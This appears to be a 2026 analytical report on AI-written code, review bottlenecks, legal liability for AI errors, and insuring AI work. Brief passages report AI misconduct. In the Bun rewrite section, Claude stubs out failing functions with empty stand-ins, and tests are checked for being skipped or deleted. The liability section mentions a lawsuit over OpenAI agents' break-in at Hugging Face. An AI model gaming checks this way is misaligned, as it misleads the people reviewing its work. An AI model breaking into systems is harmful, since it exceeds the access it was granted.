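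A programmer who wants to change a program usually works on a copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on. Software builds the changed program and tests it by running pieces of the code and comparing the results with the right answers. A reviewer then approves the change, asks for revisions or closes it. Once somebody merges an approved change into the main copy of the code, it goes out with the next release, often to a small group of users first. Monitoring software checks for crashes and slowdowns, and if something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version.

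Many software mistakes cost little if the team can quickly roll back the change that caused them. Suppose one change in 100 has a fault that costs $10,000 for every hour it stays in use. If the team rolls the change back within six minutes, the expected loss is $10 per change, so a half-hour review at $120 an hour isn't worth its $60 cost, even if it would catch every fault. If nobody notices the fault for a day, the expected loss is $2,400 per change, and the review is well worth paying for. But rolling back can't retrieve leaked customer data or money sent to the wrong account.

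### When reviewers can't keep up

Microsoft has published figures on a coding agent's work in dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, engineers used the agent to open 878 pull requests there.

| | Agent's pull requests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, out of those merged or closed | 67.9% | 87.1% (Microsoft staff) |
| Median comments on a merged pull request | 10 | 7 (all human authors) |
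| Merged after another person added code | 52% | 10% (all human authors) |
| Reversed after merging | 0.6% | 0.8% (everything except the agent's) |

The agent's code held up about as well as other code once it was merged, although three reversals are too few to show a difference. Getting it merged took more human work, even though engineers tended to give the agent simpler tasks than the ones they did themselves.

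Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote the account, opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight in January 2026. He estimated that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them. "The bottleneck has moved," he wrote. Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's pull requests, so the project depended heavily on two people's time.

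Reviewing the agent's work was still worthwhile. In one case, Toub took five minutes to review a one-line fix for a bug that he thought would have taken him hours, perhaps a day, to find. By the rule derived from GDPval, an hour spent reviewing a four-hour task saves time on average if the agent succeeds in more than 25% of cases. This agent succeeded 67.9% of the time, although the rule leaves out the time people spent improving its code. The shortage of reviewers limited how much AI code the team could accept, but writing the code by hand still wasn't the better choice.

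Poor preparation held the agent back too. At first it couldn't download the packages it needed to build the program, and nobody had given it instructions for the project. Microsoft merged 38% of the pull requests the agent made before the first fixes to this setup, and 69% of those it made afterwards. The early sample is small, but the gain fits the view that firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI.

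Merged pull requests across GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, tripled in less than a year to 220 million a month, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. The number of experienced reviewers is very unlikely to have tripled too. But many of these changes are probably in personal projects that nobody else reviewed, so the total is weak evidence of what happens inside firms.

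### Passing the tests and passing review

The shortage of reviewers wouldn't matter much if tests could settle whether code was good enough. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, uses only tests to score a model's solution. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

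Project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, so METR divides a model's approval rate by 68%, and a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A firm in a hurry might accept clumsy code and spend more on maintenance later, but it can't accept a fix that doesn't work, and both kinds had passed the tests. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because a test written for one change may reject other correct solutions, though METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

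The models in METR's study each had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. At Microsoft, by contrast, about 70% of the agent's merged pull requests changed after a person first commented. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The results are evidence that passing tests isn't enough, but weaker evidence of how much of current models' code a maintainer would reject.

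METR's best-known result on programmers comes from a trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, METR (2026) randomly allowed or banned AI on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both estimates are consistent with no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% time saving overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

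The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part at all, though METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put them off. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but the experiment can't show how much faster developers had become by 2026. Developers timed whole tasks, so a small saving could mean AI wrote the code very quickly and people then spent a long time checking it.

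### Two rewrites with a program to copy

The largest savings have come from projects where the right answer already existed. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation, which took 11 days.

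Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the resulting guide on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated all 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, and worked through the failing tests. At least two AI reviewers looked for faults in every change, seeing only the code and not the writer's reasoning. Sumner also read much of the code himself. When he found a recurring fault, such as Claude replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

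Bun's existing tests made this possible. They were written in TypeScript, a different language from the program's, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the Rust version. They made more than a million comparisons on each of the main operating systems. He didn't merge the new code until every test passed, and he checked that none had been skipped or deleted.

The tests didn't catch everything. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. It also fixed 128 bugs from the old version. One of the 19 faults came from a line that both updated a list and checked the result. Zig always ran the line, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of release versions, so the list was no longer updated there. The line looked almost the same in both languages, so someone reading the code could easily miss the mistake.

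GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. The old program served as a specification for the new one, although Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss a program's undocumented behaviour. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests, averaging more than 6,000 lines each, and says the team used automated tests and human review. Toub led this project too. His colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

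The next table compares the AI's reported cost with what full human review might have cost. The figures are based on the assumptions that engineers cost $120 an hour, Sumner worked ten-hour days, and a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New code | 1,009,000 lines | 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | $165,000 | $120,000 |
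| Lead engineer's time | $13,200 | $14,400 (about three weeks) |
| Reading every line once | $303,000 | $240,000 |

Compute was about nine tenths of the cost of each project, not counting the time of colleagues who helped. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, which would have cost $720,000 at the same rate. Reading every line would have raised the cost with AI from about $178,000 to $481,000. That is still cheaper than translating by hand, but the reading would have taken one person 15 months.

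Good tests therefore saved more money than free compute would have. They made Bun a suitable project, but they don't explain why the rewrite happened in 2026, because Bun had most of them before then. The timing depended on a better model. Sumner had gained access to a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and even then he didn't expect the attempt to work.

Neither rewrite clearly replaced human workers. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the translation and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) likewise says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. AI did work that would have taken several people a year or more, but the employers wouldn't have paid anyone to do it.

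### Less human review per line

Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder to verify than a copy of an old version, because teams often discover what they want by trial and error. Agents have still written large new programs. OpenAI describes a product that three engineers built in five months by directing its coding agent, Codex. They started with no human-written code and ended with about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests. At 400 lines an hour, reading everything once would have taken about 2,500 hours, which is roughly all the working time three people have in five months. They also had to direct the agent, so they can't have read it all closely.

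*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) gives the clearest description of how a team decides which code changes to read. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft product that carries out office tasks. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into its code. If they had done nothing but review for eight hours, they would have had less than four minutes for each. At 30 minutes each, the low end of Toub's estimate for his nine pull requests, the reviews would have taken 76 people a full day. Instead, automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on riskier changes, effects on live systems, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

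This was presumably an exceptional day, and Microsoft has an interest in making its own tools look good. A count of pull requests is also a poor measure of how much work each contained. More importantly, the article's headline figure comes without a defect rate, so it can't show whether the unread changes were as good as the ones people read.

Anthropic's figures suggest a similar change across a whole company. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer's reviewing time rose from one hour a day to eight, and the amount to review grew as fast as the amount written, each line would get only about 18% of the time it used to. Some of that drop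 may come from faster reviewing, as AI summarises changes and points out likely faults, but people must also be reading some code less closely or not at all.

Less thorough review could let through more of the mistakes that cause outages. Amazon reportedly tightened its requirements for senior approval after a series of outages, which suggests that a firm will pay for more review when faults reach its customers. The reports don't show that AI-written code caused the outages, or that outages are more common than when people wrote all the code. If firms require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change, the number of senior engineers will again limit how much AI-written code they can use.

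So far, the burden of reviewing code hasn't stopped these companies from having AI write it. They have automated part of the checking and no longer read every line. In their accounts, they don't report managing with fewer engineers as a result. At Microsoft, a fifth of the agent's pull requests that addressed a recorded issue were for issues more than two years old, and Toub's total output rose. Employers that get more software from the same staff aren't replacing them, even if AI now writes most of the code, though they may still hire fewer junior engineers.

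The engineers may also be valuable for their judgment, as well as for checking code. Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, says an automatic AI security check can block any pull request at the company. He expects machines to take over reviewing code for correctness and security, and wants people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making (龙, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*). Sottiaux sells the tool that would do the reviewing, but the idea fits Agrawal and colleagues' view that judgment is the scarce input. These firms can't yet test that view, because they all still rely on engineers to check at least the riskiest changes.

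## Who pays when AI work goes wrong

Unlike bad code, wrong advice can't be rolled back once a customer has acted on it. The law determines who pays for the loss, and therefore how much of it an employer has to weigh against the savings from AI.

### Four kinds of liability

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care, so a firm that took reasonable care is not negligent even if its work turns out to be wrong. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, usually without the victim having to prove carelessness. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when its staff are negligent in doing their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them well.

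Vicarious liability may disappear when AI replaces an employee. If a clerk at a travel company carelessly gives a customer the wrong refund rule, the company is liable for the clerk's negligence. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer isn't a legal person, so it can't be negligent. The customer has to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the chatbot, and may lose if the company tested it well. Replacing the clerk could therefore reduce the company's liability for the same mistake, unless courts treat the chatbot's words as the company's own.

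### Care and the amount of AI work

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. A firm is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes harm less likely, P is the drop in probability. In the hypothetical $100 task, AI makes a $1,000 mistake 10% of the time, and review lowers this to 2%. Review and rework cost $48 and prevent $80 of expected harm, so a firm that skips them is negligent.

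The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability can both lead a firm to take proper care, but the choice between them affects how much of a risky activity it does. Under a negligence rule, a firm that reviews its AI's work isn't negligent, so its clients bear the $20 of expected loss from mistakes that reviewers miss. Under strict liability, the firm bears that loss. The table applies both rules to the firm with 500 tasks, each of which costs between $50 and $100 when a person does it.

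| Rule | Does the firm review? | Firm's cost per AI task | Tasks that go to AI | Total cost to the firm and its clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | $75 | 250 | $34,375 |
| Negligence | Yes | $55 | 450 | $36,375 |
| No liability | No | $7 | 500 | $53,500 |

If people did all 500 tasks, the total cost would be $37,500. With no liability, the firm gives every task to AI, which leaves the firm and its clients together $16,000 worse off than if AI didn't exist. The clients in effect subsidise the replacement of workers. Under a negligence rule the subsidy is smaller, but it still moves to AI 200 tasks that people could do more cheaply once all losses are counted.

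In the table, the firm pays for every human mistake, although under a negligence rule a careful employee's mistakes also fall on clients. If those mistakes cost clients $10 a task, the firm's cost of using a person drops by $10 too, and the firm gives AI 350 tasks instead of 450. The size of the subsidy depends on how much more harm AI does than the person it replaces.

Strict liability can also make AI safer and so speed up the replacement of workers. Suppose a new checking tool costs $10 a task and raises the share of mistakes caught from 80% to 95%. The expected loss falls from $20 to $5 a task, so a strictly liable firm buys the tool. Its full cost drops to $70 a task, and 50 more tasks go to AI. Liability may also lead firms to use AI for tasks where mistakes do less damage. If a mistake costs $100 instead of $1,000, AI without review costs only $17 a task, even when the firm pays for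 every mistake.

Liability gives a firm too little reason to check AI work if the firm can't pay for the harm it causes. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a $200 check cuts the risk of a $1 million loss from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, preventing $900 of expected harm. A firm with only $50,000 to lose would save just $45 by checking, so it skips the check. This could apply to a small firm that uses AI for risky work, or to the start-up that sold it the software.

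### The firm that uses the AI

The firm that puts AI in front of customers is the easiest to sue, because the customers know who it is. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who booked flights in November 2022 after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. A page the chatbot linked to said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

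Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

The tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer as Air Canada's own misrepresentation, which largely closes the gap left by vicarious liability. But it still applied a negligence test, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It didn't say how much care would have been enough, so a company with good records of its testing might do better. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

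California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation as a supporter of the bill and its Chamber of Commerce as an opponent.

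The statute doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault, so the developer and the user can still blame each other. Connecticut has passed a similar rule for employers. They have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

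Where a professional signs the work, that person may also face a malpractice claim or lose their licence.

### The firm that supplies the AI

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the supplier of an AI tool can be liable for decisions that its customers used to make themselves. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software. Employers rejected every application, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

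Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which would make the company their agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether intentionally or not.

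The judge reasoned in part that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria. On that view, a supplier's legal risk grows as its product takes over more of the recruiter's judgment. There is little risk in selling a searchable database of applicants, but a company whose software replaces the recruiter could be liable for decisions the recruiter used to make.

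An agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that employers have enough control over Workday's software, even though they can't see how it ranks people, because they can switch features off, audit the results, override decisions or end the contract. Under agency law, someone can have the right to control an agent without exercising that right. Chang also argues that the theory should survive the federal government's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the wording of the statute and on common law.

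Workday says its customers decide whom to reject. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 the company failed to get claims under California law thrown out. Lawyers at Duane Morris note that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday tried to stop applicants from suing as a group. The company argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

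Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants would have to sue one by one. Few would find that worthwhile, so the company's expected liability would fall sharply even if its software did discriminate.

Other suits against developers are also undecided. Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, is seeking at least $110 million from Google over allegedly false statements about its business in Google's AI Overviews (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the company built AI without proper safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

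### Shifting the risk by contract

Suppliers and their customers can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A liability cap limits what the supplier must pay, often to a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, such as those from a third party's claim. A warranty is a promise about the product, for instance that it will work as described, and the customer can claim if it doesn't. Several AI companies indemnify business customers against copyright claims over AI output, but they don't usually promise that the output is accurate.

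Suppose a supplier charges $3 for each contract summary and a customer orders 20,000 a year, for $60,000 in fees. If the expected loss from missed errors is $20 per summary, it totals $400,000 a year. To cover that loss in full, the supplier would have to raise its price from $3 to $23 per summary. If the contract instead caps liability at a year's fees, the customer bears at least $340,000 of the expected loss.

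This arrangement can make sense, since the customer knows how it will use the summaries and can decide which to check. But it gives the supplier less reason to prevent errors that it could fix for all its customers at once. A small customer that accepts a risk it can't afford may also go bankrupt and leave the victims with nothing.

A contract also doesn't settle who was at fault. Rosanes notes that a business may blame the developer for an agent's mistake, while the developer says the customer set the agent up wrongly or gave it too much access. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, SGR Law expects the Workday case to increase the risk of indemnity disputes and of further claims against employers.

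### What new product liability law leaves out

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

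The directive makes it easier to sue over complicated technology. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can rebut this. Contracts can't limit the victim's rights. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It isn't clear how this defence will apply to AI, since developers know that their models make mistakes but can't predict most of them.

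For most office work, the more important limit is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use only for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Someone hurt by faulty diagnostic software can therefore claim, but a company that overpays because of a bad contract summary can't, nor can an applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects. As a result, the directive raises the cost of replacing people with AI far more in medicine and driving than in accounting or recruitment. It also counts a firm that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic AI could be liable.

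A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have gone further. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence, and would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. People with purely financial losses must still rely on contracts and on each country's own law.

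Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Because that protection depends on a professional using the tool, the RISE Act would give developers a reason to sell to professionals rather than try to replace them.

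### The EU's human oversight rule

The EU AI Act instead regulates some systems before they do any harm. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

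These rules don't generally require a person to check every output. Oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and how it is used. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exemptions, for example in some police work. For other high-risk systems, an employer could assign one person to oversee a large number of decisions if that oversight is effective, but the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that it would be.

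Article 14 has not taken effect either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the article's start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Employers may already be preparing, but the rule itself can't have stopped anyone from replacing workers in 2026.

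Official cost estimates are fairly modest. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act put the cost of time spent on human oversight at about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours, or 9 to 14 seconds per decision if a system makes 50,000 decisions a year. Spending five minutes on every decision would cost about €167,000, so the estimate is plausible only if overseers read a small share of the output.

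Estimates of the total cost are higher. For certain high-risk systems, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives €29,300 per system per year. For one system, €29,300 would use up 29% of an employer's saving from replacing two workers at €50,000 each, but only 3% of the saving from replacing twenty.

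Suppliers can spread the cost even further. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so €40,400 would come to about €3.50 per customer. The Act therefore seems likely to favour AI from large suppliers over systems that firms build themselves, but to do little to protect the jobs that either could replace.

Critics think the burden is heavier than these figures suggest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly bought time. The Omnibus partly supports the critics, since it describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected, largely because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and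 August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Some of the cost should fall once firms know what they have to do.

### Small payouts and large claims

The C$812 Air Canada had to pay is about a week's wages for someone who earns C$42,000 a year. If each chatbot conversation saves C$5 of staff time, the airline would recover the money in 163 conversations. Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government was larger, but it didn't compensate anyone for harm. On this evidence, liability for routine mistakes has cost employers very little compared with the wages AI could save.

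In the GDPval calculation, GPT-5.5 saves about $220 a task compared with an expert, but a large claim could cancel the saving on thousands of tasks. A $1 million judgment would cancel it on about 4,500 tasks, and a judgment of $110 million, the amount Wolf River wants from Google, would cancel it on 500,000.

Even a huge judgment can be small per decision if AI makes enough decisions. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications over the period covered by the lawsuit. If the company had to pay $1 billion, that would be 91 cents per application, the cost of about 80 seconds of a recruiter's time at $40 an hour. But if its AI had scored only one application in ten, the cost per scored application would be $9.09, or nearly 14 minutes of the recruiter's time. A recruiter may well spend less than 14 minutes on a CV, so liability on this scale could cancel out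 the savings from using AI.

Past payouts probably understate the cost. Settlements are often confidential, and Mobley's case has run for almost four years without a decision on the merits. Firms may also have avoided claims by keeping AI away from their riskiest work or by reviewing its output carefully, in which case fear of liability is partly why payouts are low. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. That suggests losses are fairly common, but it doesn't show how large they are or who could have sued.

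A short record also can't rule out rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI for the same kind of work for a year and none of them pays a claim. By the same rule as for clean samples, the true rate could still be as high as three claims per 1,000 firms a year. If a claim costs $1 million, the expected cost is at most $3,000 per firm a year, which shouldn't deter a firm that would save a $50,000 salary. If a claim costs $50 million, the expected cost could be as high as $150,000, and the firm might be right to keep the worker.

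In customer service and similar work, where each mistake costs little, employers who avoid using AI mainly for fear of being sued are probably overestimating the risk. Caution is easier to justify where one fault can harm thousands of people. A biased recruiter affects applicants at one company, but a biased hiring model can treat applicants the same way at every company that uses it, and those applicants can try to sue together.

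## Insuring AI work

A firm that fears a rare $50 million claim can pay an insurer to take on some of the risk. The firm then swaps part of an unpredictable loss for a yearly premium, which it can weigh against the wages AI would save. If insurers refuse to cover AI errors, or charge a lot for it, a cautious firm may keep people on work that AI already does well.

### How an insurer sets the premium

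To price a policy, an insurer starts with frequency (how often customers make claims) and severity (how much each claim costs). Suppose it sells professional liability insurance, which covers claims that a professional's work was negligent, to 1,000 accounting firms. If one firm in 100 has a claim each year and the average claim costs $1 million, the expected annual payout is $10,000 per firm. The insurer adds its expenses and the cost of the capital it must hold in case of a bad year.

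That last item depends heavily on whether claims arrive separately or together. In the first column below, accountants at the 1,000 firms make mistakes independently. In the second, all the firms use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs each firm $1 million. The insurer holds enough money to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and investors want an annual return of 8% on the money held beyond the expected payout.

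| | Independent human errors | One shared model fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most likely outcome | About ten claims | No claims |
| Money the insurer must hold | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $10,720 | $89,200 |

The premium is eight times as high for the same expected loss. These are extreme cases, since many of a model's mistakes affect only one client. A large insurer can also use the same capital to back its storm and fire policies, because those disasters seldom strike in the same year as a software fault, so the real premium would be lower. But faults shared by some clients are a realistic worry. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could turn one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims. Spreading customers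 across several AI suppliers would help less than an insurer might hope, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies tend to be wrong on the same cases.

An insurer can reduce its exposure by capping what it pays each firm for AI errors. With a cap of $100,000, the shared fault costs the insurer at most $100 million, and the same calculation gives a premium of $8,920. Each firm then covers the remaining $900,000 itself. Insurers call a cap on one kind of loss a sub-limit, and some already use sub-limits for AI.

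Repeated errors also make it hard to say how many claims there are, as Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out in a summary of a report from the Lloyd's insurance market. Suppose an accounting firm's AI makes the same tax mistake for 100 clients, costing each of them $50,000. The firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim, after the firm pays the first $10,000. If the mistakes count as 100 claims, the insurer pays $4 million and the firm $1 million, but if they count as one, the insurer pays $1 million and the firm $4 million. If each client lost only $8,000, though, the firm would want the losses treated as one claim, because each loss alone would be below the $10,000 the firm has to pay first.

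### Pricing without a loss history

An insurer needs about 100 claims to estimate their frequency to within 20%. If one in 100 firms makes a claim each year, an insurer covering 1,000 firms would need about ten years to collect that many, and the firms would have changed models many times by then. The risk of a fault that affects many firms at once is even harder to price. If all 1,000 firms use the same model, a year of records from all of them shows little more about the chance of such a fault than a year of records from one firm.

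The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, had no claims data on AI, so in 2025 it surveyed underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and on what terms. Asked about AI giving a professional's clients wrong advice, 58% thought a loss might use up the policy's full limit, and 89% thought firms were managing the risk adequately. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 58% is at most about 11 people. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI.

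Lawsuits don't supply the missing data on AI errors. According to figures from the broker Gallagher in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), AI-related suits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025. But a third of the cases were patent, copyright and privacy claims, which don't show how often AI gets a tax return wrong.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, say that an insurer can't easily tell careful users of AI from careless ones. In their survey of 600 companies, firms that used AI heavily or had already had serious AI failures were more interested in insurance. Suppose half of all firms are careful, with expected losses of $5,000 a year, and the other half are careless, with expected losses of $15,000. At an annual premium of $10,000, the careful firms have reason to drop out, and the insurer then loses an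 average of $5,000 a year on each firm that stays.

### From silence to exclusions

Insurers wrote most existing policies before generative AI, so the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude its mistakes. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Such policies may still pay. For example, an employment practices policy may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool (Jones Day, 2026).

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes coverage for all three when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under coverage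 for a firm's products and finished work.

The ISO forms could matter a lot to builders and manufacturers. They make little difference to a client who loses money because of a bad contract summary, since general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses from bad advice. For office work, the exclusions that matter are in professional liability policies, also known as errors and omissions (E&O) insurance.

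The insurer Hamilton introduced an AI exclusion as early as 2024. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes its wording, which excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Another insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions (E&O) policies and for policies that protect company directors and the managers of benefit plans. The Berkley exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, this definition could include software that companies have used for decades.

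*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) sets out an absolute exclusion with the same definition. It removes cover for claims over a firm's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, and for claims over promises made by a chatbot. An airline with this wording would itself have to pay for a mistake like Air Canada's.

Courts may not apply these clauses literally. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for companies that buy insurance, argues that judges usually read exclusions narrowly and reject readings that would leave the customer with almost no cover. If a lawsuit includes one claim that the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to pay to defend the whole suit. No major ruling has yet tested an AI exclusion, so a firm that relies on these arguments may have to sue its insurer to find out whether it has cover.

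### How many policies carry an exclusion

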